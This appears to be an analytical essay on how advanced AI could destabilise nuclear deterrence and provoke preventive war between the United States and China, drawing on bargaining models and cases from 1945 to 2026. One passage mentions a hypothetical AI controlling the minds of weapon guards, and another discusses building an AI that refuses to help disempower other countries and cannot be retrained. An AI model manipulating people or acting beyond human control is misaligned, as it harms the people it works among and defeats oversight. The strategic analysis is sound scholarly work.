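The number of warheads that arrive in retaliation is the size of the arsenal multiplied by the share that survives the first strike and the share of survivors that gets past the defences. China has about 600 warheads. If a strike destroyed 90 per cent of them and defences stopped 95 per cent of the rest, three would get through. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, say that China is on course for about 1,500 warheads by 2035. Seven or eight would then get through after the same strike, with the same defences. To reduce that to three, the strike would have to destroy 96 per cent of the arsenal. These figures assume that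 every Chinese warhead can reach the United States, which makes the attacker's task look harder than it is.

The table shows what happens to 200 surviving warheads as defences improve.

| Share stopped | Average number that arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | about 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 95% | 10 | about 1 in 28,500 |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

The last column assumes that each interception succeeds or fails independently. But a decoy that fooled the software once might fool it every time. A system that stops 95 per cent of warheads on average could have a 95 per cent chance of stopping all 200 and a 5 per cent chance of stopping none. Its owners could not find out by testing which kind of system they had.

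Strategists disagree about what would count as a successful nuclear attack. Most academic theorists hold that no political gain could justify the disaster of even a few retaliatory warheads landing on cities, so an attack makes sense only if it is almost certain to be perfect. American policy has long followed the principle of damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as far less bad than losing 20. By that standard, raising the interception rate from 90 to 99 per cent matters a great deal, even though some warheads could still get through.

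Suppose the enemy has 600 nuclear warheads, a first strike would destroy two-thirds of them, and defences would stop 95 per cent of those launched. Ten warheads would get through if a leader attacked first, compared with 30 if the leader waited and the enemy launched everything, and none if the enemy never launched. In a calm period, attacking would mean accepting ten explosions when waiting might bring none. In a crisis, however, the leader might think the enemy was about to fire. A leader who wanted only to minimise the average number of explosions at home would attack if the chance of an enemy launch seemed greater than one in three.

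If the strike could destroy 90 per cent of the enemy's arsenal, the threshold would fall to one in ten, and at 99 per cent it would fall to one in a hundred. With equally good defences in both cases, the threshold is always the share of the arsenal that would survive. An attack could therefore become tempting long before it was perfect, but mainly to a leader who already expected war. Fearon similarly thinks a planned attack in peacetime is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will fire first.

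The calculation ignores deaths in the other country, which might restrain real leaders. Pimpale warns that this restraint could weaken too, because very accurate missiles would need much smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

### Whether countermeasures would hold

Fearon's case is that a disarming strike would need thousands of sensors, missiles and people to all perform as planned on the first attempt, with no realistic rehearsal. AI cannot predict a choice that a general makes by tossing a coin in private, and it cannot calculate reliable odds for an event that has never happened. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further and argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine the sensor data such a strike needs, though Winter-Levy would not go that far.

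Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects superintelligence to find a rival's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib think this could be right but are unsure. They warn against underrating AI, and also against imagining an AI that can do anything. Fearon similarly complains that whenever a countermeasure is proposed, somebody can imagine a more powerful AI that defeats it, until the AI is controlling the minds of the people who guard the weapons. Fearon admits to having no answer to that, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems.

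Much of the disagreement is about speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the danger depends on whether AI gives one side an advantage faster than the other can adapt. Some adaptations, such as netting and decoys, are cheap, but new submarines take years to build. If progress were gradual, Fearon's argument would be strong, because the weaker state could see satellites and interceptors going up and respond. An intelligence explosion might leave it no time to do so. The weaker state might not even notice a software breakthrough that let its rival locate its launchers from data the rival already had.

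A government would still have to decide whether to act on a sudden breakthrough. Lalwani imagines advisers telling a president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 per cent certainty, and doubts that the president would simply believe it. Armed forces also take time to test new systems and change their plans. These are good reasons to expect delay, but they depend on the caution of particular leaders, and an AI with a long record of being right would be harder to doubt.

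The loser of the race might be much worse off even if it kept its nuclear deterrent. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States. They think that if China won the race, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory but probably could not threaten nuclear war over the South China Sea.

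### When a state wrongly believes it is vulnerable

A government that fears a disarming strike will act on that fear even if the strike is technically impossible. In the same collection as Fearon's chapter, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can do. Miles Brundage adds that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

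If Beijing wrongly suspected that an American AI could track its submarines, the belief would be difficult to correct because the evidence would be in American computers. Washington could deny having the ability, but it would also deny it if it were true, since revealing it would let China take countermeasures. Uncertainty about whether every weapon can be found discourages an attacker, but it also frightens the defender.

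The defender's obvious responses make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy lists driving mobile launchers faster, cutting radio contact to give a rival fewer signals to intercept, and letting lower-ranking officers order a launch. Pimpale expects governments to rely more on launch on warning, even before anyone has finished building the satellites and interceptors they fear. A state that believes only 60 of its 600 warheads would survive an attack has a strong reason to launch before the attack lands, even if that belief is false. But if a state launches on warning, a false alarm can start a nuclear war.

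### War by mistake

AI could also contribute to a nuclear war without giving anyone a decisive advantage, for example by shortening the time leaders have to make decisions. They have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to confirm an attack and choose a response. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI to steer around sensors and defences, could cut this to less than ten minutes. People under such pressure tend to settle on the first idea anyone suggests.

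Governments may turn to automated warning systems to recover some of the lost time. Software can read sensor data much faster than people, but its designers have no data from a nuclear war to train it on. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle. A system could work well for years and then fail when both sides moved forces in ways its training data didn't include. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* leaves open whether an AI would have dismissed the false alarm of 1983, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did.

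Accurate warnings can mislead people too. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*) describes an exercise in which AI correctly detects that an enemy's mobile launchers are moving, and a worried official takes this as a possible sign of attack. But states also disperse their launchers to protect them, so better surveillance could cause alarm over a defensive move.

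Slovic and Lin think leaders are poorly equipped to weigh what AI tells them. They describe an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults imagined a winnable ground war with Iran and a nuclear strike that would end it sooner. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent among people told it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 27.6 per cent among those told it would kill two million. When people saw both options together, support for the larger strike fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent because the worse option made 100,000 deaths look moderate.

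Everyone in the experiment had clear casualty estimates, so more accurate AI would not have solved the problem. An AI that drew up a president's list of options could influence the choice by what it included. However, the experiment did not involve AI, and the participants were members of the public considering an enemy that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. A president facing Russia or China would have to consider the risk of nuclear retaliation against American cities.

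Overreliance on AI can also begin much lower in the chain of command. According to a CNN investigation, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in 2026 because of a flawed intelligence report prepared with AI (*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, The Straits Times, 2026).

The most extreme step would be to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib expect that more states might consider this if they feared that AI-guided drones could kill their leaders. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its nuclear command. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest another motive, which is to make threats more believable by removing the chance that a leader will lose their nerve. They asked British members of parliament and the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening a nuclear attack on any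 NATO country that came to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it.

AI Frontiers replies that states have strong reasons not to hand over these decisions. An enemy might manipulate the system by feeding it false data. Elected leaders would face public outrage, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for using AI in nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence about Chinese priorities, although a military would be unlikely to publicize its most secret nuclear projects.

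These reasons make a fully automatic launch system unlikely in normal times, but they are weaker for a government that expects a strike to kill its leaders. That fear led Moscow to build Perimeter, though even Perimeter left the final decision to an officer. Herbert Lin, whom the Modern War Institute essay cites, points out that it is often unclear whether promises to keep humans in control apply to the assessment of early warnings. A president could keep sole authority to launch and still have only a few minutes, and only a machine's judgement, to decide whether missiles were really on their way.

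## When a state that is falling behind would attack

Leaders could also start a war deliberately, with accurate information and plenty of time to think. This is harder to explain than a war by mistake, because fighting destroys things that both sides want. The AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney imagines, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a strong country with an 80 per cent chance of beating a weak one. Both would do better if the weak country handed over 80 per cent of what they would have fought over, because they would get roughly the division that a war would produce on average without anyone dying.

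*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to reach such a bargain. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, which it has a motive to hide or exaggerate. The second is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even if both sides know everything about each other.

### Why a promise is not enough

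In Fearon's model, two countries divide something valuable every year, for ever. It could be trade, territory or influence over their neighbours. Each year one country makes a demand, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins a war takes everything from then on. The country making the demands is rising, so its chance of winning a war increases from p₁ this year to p₂ in every later year.

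The declining state can foresee that next year the rising state will demand as much as it can get without provoking a war. To keep the peace, the rising state can offer to take nothing this year, but because of the commitment problem it cannot make credible promises about later years. The declining state attacks if one good year is worth less to it than its present chance of winning everything.

Fearon argues that a declining state may attack because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, even if it does not expect to be invaded. If the United States built a superintelligence first, Beijing might have to give way on Taiwan, trade and its own weapons programmes without ever facing an American attack. The rising state does not have to be greedy for the declining state to attack, and the model assumes that both governments understand each other's motives perfectly and would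 like to avoid the losses of war.

### Working out when an attack pays

Suppose everything the two countries divide in a year is worth 1, and let δ be the value today of receiving 1 next year. If δ is 0.95, controlling everything forever is worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20. Let c be the damage war does to the declining state, measured in years' worth of the stakes.

- If the declining state attacks now, it can expect (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c.
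- If it waits, it gets at most 1 this year. After that, the rising state will leave it no better off than if it fought next year, so waiting is worth at most 1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c].

The first amount is larger than the second when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

If the rising state's chance of winning jumps from 0.5 to 0.95, with δ at 0.95, the left side is 0.4025 and the right side is 0.0025c. The formula then seems to justify a war with losses of up to 161 years' worth of the stakes, which is absurd because the entire future is worth only 20. The error arises because the formula lets the rising state demand more than the entire future. With these numbers, that happens once the losses from war exceed one year's stakes.

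Above that cost, waiting is worth exactly 1, because the state gets all of this year's stakes and nothing afterwards. Attacking is worth half of 20, minus the cost of the war. Attacking is therefore the better choice if the war costs less than nine years' stakes, or 45 per cent of the value of the whole future. This limit is still very high, which explains why a jump in power on this scale worries theorists so much.

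### Adding the risk of nuclear war

If the harm of a conventional war equals two years' stakes, attacking is worth 8 and waiting is worth 1. But an attack on a nuclear power might lead to nuclear war. Let q be the chance that it does, and N the harm of a nuclear war, measured on the same scale. Attacking is then worth 8(1 − q) − Nq, so it is better than waiting only if q is below 7/(8 + N).

| How bad nuclear war would be | N | An attack pays if the chance of nuclear war is below |
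|---|---|---|
| No worse than getting nothing | 0 | 87.5% |
| As bad as controlling everything is good | 20 | 25% |
| Ten times as bad as that | 200 | 3.4% |
| A hundred times as bad | 2,000 | 0.35% |

The top row fits a government that considers being dominated as bad as being destroyed. Most leaders probably belong further down. A government in the third row would have to be almost 97 per cent sure that it could attack a nuclear-armed rival without starting a nuclear war.

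The limit is higher if a government also fears that its rival will lose control of its AI. If the government in the third row thought there was a 5 per cent chance of this, and considered it as bad as nuclear war, it would attack at a nuclear risk of up to 8.2 per cent. This assumes that the attack would remove the danger completely.

A raid on data centres would probably only delay a rival's project. If the declining state kept everything for two more years as a result, it would gain less than two years' stakes. The acceptable risk of nuclear war in the third row would then fall to 0.9 per cent, even if the raid caused the attacker no losses. Leaders who doubt that they can stop a project permanently therefore have much less reason to attack.

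### How large and how fast the shift must be

Fearon's inequality predicts war too often. If the losses from a war equal two years' worth of the stakes, a rise in the rival's chance of winning from 50 to just over 53 per cent is enough to justify an attack. Shifts of that size happen fairly often without leading to war.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) sets a stricter test. In this version, war permanently destroys a share of the prize, and the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, the declining state gains by attacking only if its rival's chance of winning would otherwise rise from 50 to at least about 64 per cent in a single year. If the chance would rise from 50 to 95 per cent in that year, the declining state gains by attacking as long as war would destroy less than about 29 per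 cent of the prize.

Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by avoiding war, so the speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize and the rise from 50 to 95 per cent were spread evenly over ten years, the declining state would never gain by attacking. It would lose only 4.5 percentage points a year, and the rising state could make up for that with concessions while it was still weak. An intelligence explosion would be dangerous because it might fit the same change into a year or less.

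Fearon notes that a rising state may want to give away or limit the sources of its new strength to avoid being attacked. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains for this reason. A state leading in AI could perhaps do something similar by sharing chips or access to its models, but it would have to act before its advantage became decisive.

### Four things leaders would weigh

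*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies this theory to AGI. RAND later published it as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The paper identifies four variables that affect whether a government would attack.

A state that is falling behind has more reason to attack if it expects AGI to change the balance of power greatly, quickly and for a long time. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, that state can still hope to catch up.

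The second is whether an attack would work. If AGI depends on a few enormous data centres, a rival has obvious targets. Data centres are not hard to damage. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) recounts that Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and duplicate data centres so that no single strike can stop a project. Bombing data centres would also not destroy an algorithm that researchers have already written down and copied.

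The third is the harm the attacker would bring on itself, including through retaliation. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a large air strike would be obvious, but a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination might never be traced to the government behind it. Threats of retaliation are therefore less likely to deter covert attacks.

The fourth factor is how inevitable a conflict seems. This includes the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands or invade. Fearon's model assumes that the demands will come. A government that expected its rival to be a tolerable superpower would have less reason to risk a war now.

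Burdette and Demelash conclude that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, infers from this in *Import AI 430* (2025) that people who explain the power of advanced AI to governments may be making war more likely, although keeping leaders ignorant is not an attractive alternative.

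After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The leading country may therefore be more dangerous than the one behind.

Fearon's model gives some support to worrying more about an attack by the leader than by the country that is behind. A leader might have a 95 per cent chance of winning a war today, but only a 50 per cent chance once its rival also has AGI. In the model, it would accept losses of up to 18 times what is at stake each year, twice the limit for its rival. But in Powell's version the two limits are almost the same, at about 30 and 29 per cent of the prize, because the shift in power is the same size. A more practical reason to worry about the leader is that AGI might reduce its losses in a war.

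### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman use the theory of preventive war to argue against Americans who want to race to build superintelligence. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand the stakes and act rationally to survive. If both assumptions are true, China and Russia can reason the same way as those Americans, and an American project gives them grounds to attack.

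American advocates have made the threat easy to see. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official who took this seriously could conclude from public statements alone that China's independence was in danger.

An attacker would have to act before the superintelligence was finished, because nothing could deter its owner afterwards. Katzke and Futerman expect the targets to be data centres and chip factories. A full-scale nuclear attack would be suicidal, so they think a rival might use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even a few small nuclear weapons, and gamble that the war would stay limited. The attack would only have to do enough damage to erase the American lead. They think non-nuclear options make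 an attack more likely, because leaders might expect a milder response.

That gamble looks like the weakest step in the argument. A 2026 debate over the reverse case, an American attack on China, suggests why. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former US national security official Jacob Stokes, considers how AGI would affect competition between the two countries. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), reports that Stokes wants Washington to rehearse when and how it would intervene to stop China from getting AGI first. The options he has discussed range from diplomacy to bombing Chinese data centres, and he acknowledges that bombing could lead to all-out war.

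Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's *Global Times*, replied that Beijing should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate against the American mainland as well as bases in Asia. Hu does not make policy, and he said the aim was to deter an attack. But if Chinese leaders think similarly, or if American leaders would react to the bombing of Texas as Hu would to the bombing of Inner Mongolia, it would be very hard to keep a limited strike from escalating.

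Katzke and Futerman argue persuasively that China would have a motive to attack. Anyone who says that superintelligence will let the United States dominate China has to explain why China would wait for that to happen. But China might still not attack, because a government can see a mortal threat and still decide that bombing a nuclear power would be worse.

### Reasons to doubt that a government would attack

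Leaders may not believe in superintelligence, or may not expect it to be decisive. Delaney thinks a country that built it alone would be more than 50 per cent likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. One reader of Delaney's essay, who had studied the same question, put the chance below 10 per cent. Another reader expected even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that grew too gradually to cause alarm.

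The difference between these estimates could decide whether there is a war. Suppose, in Powell's version, that a tenth of the prize is at stake in the fighting and that the rival's chance of winning will either jump from 50 to 95 per cent or stay where it is. An attack is then worthwhile only if leaders think the jump is at least 32 per cent likely, even before they consider nuclear escalation. Delaney's estimate is above that threshold and the reader's is well below it. Beliefs also seem to affect how officials would respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first favoured more aggressive action.

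Even a government that believed in the danger might not know when to attack. The political scientist Levy observes that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke an attack when they cross an important military threshold, and that the clearest example is getting a nuclear weapon. AI has no equivalent of a first nuclear test. Each new model is somewhat better than the last, experts disagree about what counts as AGI, and the most capable systems may not be public. Leaders reluctant to attack could therefore keep waiting for better evidence.

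RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that this uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking a great risk over a danger they cannot measure. Stokes wants the United States to develop technical indicators for tracking progress towards AGI. Good indicators could prevent a war over a false alarm, but they could also supply the missing threshold and give generals a date by which they would expect a decision.

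The strongest deterrent is the target's nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right that AGI is unlikely to let anyone safely disarm a nuclear power, a country that is behind has less to fear from waiting. To justify an attack, its leaders would have to believe that their own nuclear arsenal will soon be useless and bet that their rival will not retaliate with its working nuclear weapons.

A government could hold both beliefs, particularly if it expected its rival to value its own cities more than its data centres. But it would need to be confident about a technology nobody has built and about how an enemy would behave under attack. This supports Burdette and Demelash's view that the chance of such a war is low, although that chance could rise quickly if evidence of a decisive breakthrough convinced sceptical leaders.

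### Whether faster and more visible progress would help

Rapid AI progress could lead to war in two ways. First, even clear-headed leaders may have no stable peace to choose, because the leading country cannot make a binding promise about how it will use its advantage. Second, there may be a settlement that every side would prefer to war, but leaders fail to find it. They would be deciding under great stress, in an unprecedented situation, about technology that might change again before they understood it. National pride could also lead them to reject a fair settlement because it looked humiliating.

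Better analysis and more time would help leaders who are confused, but would do little for leaders who correctly see that a rival will soon be able to break any promise it makes. Those leaders need a share of power that the rival cannot take back, and a share of the wealth from AI might not satisfy them.

Delaney sees both private information and the commitment problem as risks, but considers the second more serious. Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but not which algorithms it is running or how capable the resulting AI is, though spies could discover some of this. The commitment problem is harder to solve because countries normally keep treaties partly for fear of being punished for cheating, and a decisive strategic advantage would remove that fear. If the leader could guarantee that it would share the benefits and leave other countries alone, its rivals would much rather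 accept than risk a nuclear war.

Delaney suggests two ways to make such a guarantee believable. One is much better lie detection, which might show whether leaders intend to keep their word, though sincere leaders can change their minds or lose office. The other is to build an AI that would refuse to help its own government disempower other countries. Rivals would then have to check that it had been built this way and that nobody could retrain it.

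Sarah Kreps takes a very different view in the opening essay of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which everyone expects AGI but nobody knows how close anyone else is. Governments that cannot see what their rivals are doing tend to assume the worst. Such uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1962. Kreps therefore thinks fast progress could be safer than slow progress, provided other countries can follow it.

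Under the proposal, governments and companies would release test results and disclose how much computing power they were using, but they would not have to publish their code. Outsiders could check some of this from energy use. Once AGI arrived, Kreps expects it to help leaders understand each other. For example, it could simulate how sanctions or a blockade might escalate, and rival governments could compare their forecasts. Kreps concedes that a country that opened up while its rival stayed secret might put itself at a disadvantage.

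Greater openness would help correct misunderstandings, but Fearon's declining state attacks without having misunderstood anything. Openness could even make war more likely if it revealed something a state could not tolerate. If Beijing could see how fast an American project was advancing, it might learn that it had less time than it thought. Delaney recommends transparency but worries about this effect. Powell describes how Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

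Developing AGI quickly is harder to defend than developing it openly. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which makes a long and dangerous wait seem likely. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, and fears that haste will lead developers to neglect safety. Kreps may be right that misjudgement is the main danger if AGI brings only a modest military advantage. But if the advantage is large, a faster race produces the kind of sudden shift in power that causes war in Powell's model. Slow, open progress would reduce misunderstandings and leave time for concessions.

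## What the history of nuclear rivalry shows

Governments have several times had to decide whether to attack a rival before it could build or enlarge a nuclear arsenal. These decisions are the closest real-world test of the theory of preventive war, because the leaders saw the balance of power shifting against them and had some idea how long they had to act.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1954

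Until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and its generals knew this would not last. Gentile recounts in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000) that the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini advised in 1947 that the country should be ready to attack before an enemy could do it significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff put brackets around this advice so that President Truman would consider it carefully.

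The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949, a military committee estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but might also unite the Soviet people and make them more willing to fight. The historian David Holloway notes that American planners then assumed in their emergency war plan that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union. Soviet troops could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

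Calls for war grew louder once the Soviet Union had the bomb. *NSC 68*, a 1950 National Security Council policy paper, warned that the Soviet Union would be able to deliver a heavy surprise attack within four or five years. It listed war among four possible responses but recommended a rapid military build-up. That August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards, General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview and lost his job.

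In *The President's News Conference* (1954), President Eisenhower called preventive war "an impossibility today" because it would leave several cities in ruins and so would simply be war. He had been less certain eleven months earlier, when he wondered in a private memo to his secretary of state whether an endless arms race might one day oblige the United States to start a war at the most favourable moment.

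The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon, argues that the United States refrained from attacking the Soviet Union first mainly because of what was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars. That may be right, but an attack also never looked both safe and decisive. While the United States alone had nuclear weapons, it had too few to be sure of winning, and by the time it had enough, the Soviet Union could hit back. American restraint is therefore weak evidence about what a government would do with a superintelligence that it believed could disarm its rival with little harm to itself.

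### China's first bomb, 1963 to 1964

One of President Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show how hard his administration looked for a way to prevent it. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed options ranging from propaganda to a tactical nuclear strike on a Chinese target. But in his covering memo, General Curtis LeMay called overt force "unrealistic" and suggested that Soviet cooperation might decide whether China gave in or the conflict escalated.

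Kennedy sought that cooperation in July, when he told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and predicted that having the bomb would make China "more restrained". In September Chiang Ching-kuo, Taiwan's security chief, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy, who did not want another Bay of Pigs, asked whether planes could really carry 300 to 500 men to the nuclear plant at Baotou without being shot down.

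China's first bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which was already producing it in January 1964. American intelligence analysts assumed China would use plutonium and mistook the plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. If commandos had destroyed Baotou, the enrichment plant would still have been standing. In August 1964, satellite photographs showed a tower at the Lop Nur test site, but the CIA still expected no test before 1965 because it thought China lacked the material. China tested the bomb on 16 October 1964.

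Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the most careful case against attacking China's nuclear program. He estimated that an attack would delay the program by only four or five years, might miss undiscovered sites, and could provoke retaliation against Taiwan or American bases. He also doubted that a Chinese bomb would change much. He expected Beijing to have strong reason to remain cautious, since the United States could devastate China and was beyond the reach of Chinese weapons.

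On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided to let China's first nuclear test happen rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". The president agreed, though he also approved one more approach to Moscow, which failed. He was running for re-election as the peace candidate, and Burr and Richelson cannot tell how much that influenced his decision. Kennedy had died before Robert Johnson finished his study of the military options, and nobody knows whether he would have accepted its conclusions.

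China did not attack its neighbours under the protection of its new weapons, as Kennedy had feared it would. The CIA and State Department analysts who expected caution had judged Beijing better than the president. But Robert Johnson's argument depended on the United States remaining far stronger than China after the test, so the analysts' success does not show that a state falling behind in AI could safely be as calm.

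### Moscow's threats against China, 1969

By 1969 China had tested a hydrogen bomb, although it had few means of delivering one. In March, Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river, and clashes spread along the border. Soviet leaders saw a hostile neighbour with a growing arsenal, whose leader, Mao Zedong, talked lightly about nuclear war. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration signalled that it would not welcome a Sino-Soviet war.

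Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow intended to attack. Moscow may have made the threats to get Beijing to negotiate, and border talks began in October. But Chinese leaders suspected the talks were cover for a surprise attack. They left Beijing and put their forces on alert, including their few nuclear missiles. Even if Moscow was bluffing, it had given a nuclear-armed state a reason to prepare for imminent war.

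### Attacks on Iraq and Iran

Israel bombed Osiraq, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Iraq would have built several bombs and that another Holocaust would have followed. International inspectors were monitoring the reactor, which should have made it hard to use for weapons, and experts still dispute how soon it could have helped Iraq build a bomb. Fuhrmann points out in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Israel had to destroy only one site.

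Iraq responded by trying to enrich uranium in secret and on a larger scale. American aircraft bombed its nuclear facilities in the 1991 Gulf War, but some of the facilities survived because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

The United States and Israel both considered bombing the same Syrian reactor, which makes their decisions unusually easy to compare. In 2007 Israel asked George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the air force could do so easily, but he refused because he expected an unannounced attack on a sovereign country to cause a severe backlash. Israel felt more threatened than the United States did and destroyed the reactor itself.

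Iran was a harder target because it had several nuclear sites, one of them deep inside a mountain. By the middle of 2025, inspectors had recorded more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Israel's government feared that Iran could turn this into several bombs, although the American intelligence chief had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. In 2024 Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences and Iran's ally Hezbollah, which made an attack less dangerous for Israel. Israel struck on 13 June, and American bombers hit three nuclear sites nine days later.

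Afterwards, inspectors could not locate the enriched uranium. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, judges that the two countries have so far failed to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities or coerce it into giving up the programme.

Iraq and Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons when their nuclear sites were attacked, so those attacks are poor models for an attack on American or Chinese data centres. China could not have retaliated that way in 1964 either, yet the United States chose not to attack its nuclear programme. How much the attacker feared a nuclear-armed rival seems to have mattered too. Israeli leaders thought their country might not survive one, whereas Lyndon Johnson's advisers thought the United States could live with a Chinese bomb.

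### Statistics on preventive attacks

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines attacks that governments carried out or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000 against the nuclear facilities of states without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to attack, or to consider it, when they expected the other country to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively. The study did not support the common view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers.

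One of the strongest predictors was a history of violent conflict between the two countries. Its estimated effect in the statistical model was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006 and a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8. Past conflict therefore very probably raises the risk, but by an uncertain amount. Another team later obtained the same figures from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but does not test the choice of cases.

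There have been few attacks on nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen since 1941, and most took place during wars that had already begun, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway. The list of attacks that governments considered but did not carry out depends on which archives are open. For example, historians did not publicly document Kennedy's interest in bombing China until 1988. Some states may also have avoided starting a nuclear programme because they expected an attack, and they would not appear in the data as targets.

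Fuhrmann and Kreps studied targets that had no nuclear weapons, and this limitation matters most when applying their work to a race between the United States and China. Their finding about retaliation mostly concerns conventional retaliation, so it does not show that a government would ignore the risk of losing its cities.

### Do arms races lead to war?

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes between 1816 and 1965. An arms race had preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those (82 per cent) ended in war, compared with three of the other 71 (4 per cent).

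Critics objected that Wallace had split the two world wars into many separate disputes between pairs of countries, which made a few large events look like many independent ones. In 1983 Paul Diehl re-examined the question with 86 disputes and a different measure of military build-ups. War followed three of the 12 disputes that came after a mutual build-up (25 per cent) and ten of the other 74 (14 per cent). If one of those three wars had not happened, the first figure would have been 17 per cent. Susan Sample later found a link between build-ups and war before 1945, but little sign of one among major powers afterwards.

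All three researchers started with countries that were already in a dispute, so they could not count arms races that ended without one. Governments also buy weapons because they expect a war, which would produce a correlation between arms races and war even if the weapons did not help cause the war. The evidence suggests that arms races can be a warning sign of war, but not that a race over AI would probably end in one.

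### Cuba and the false alarm of 1983

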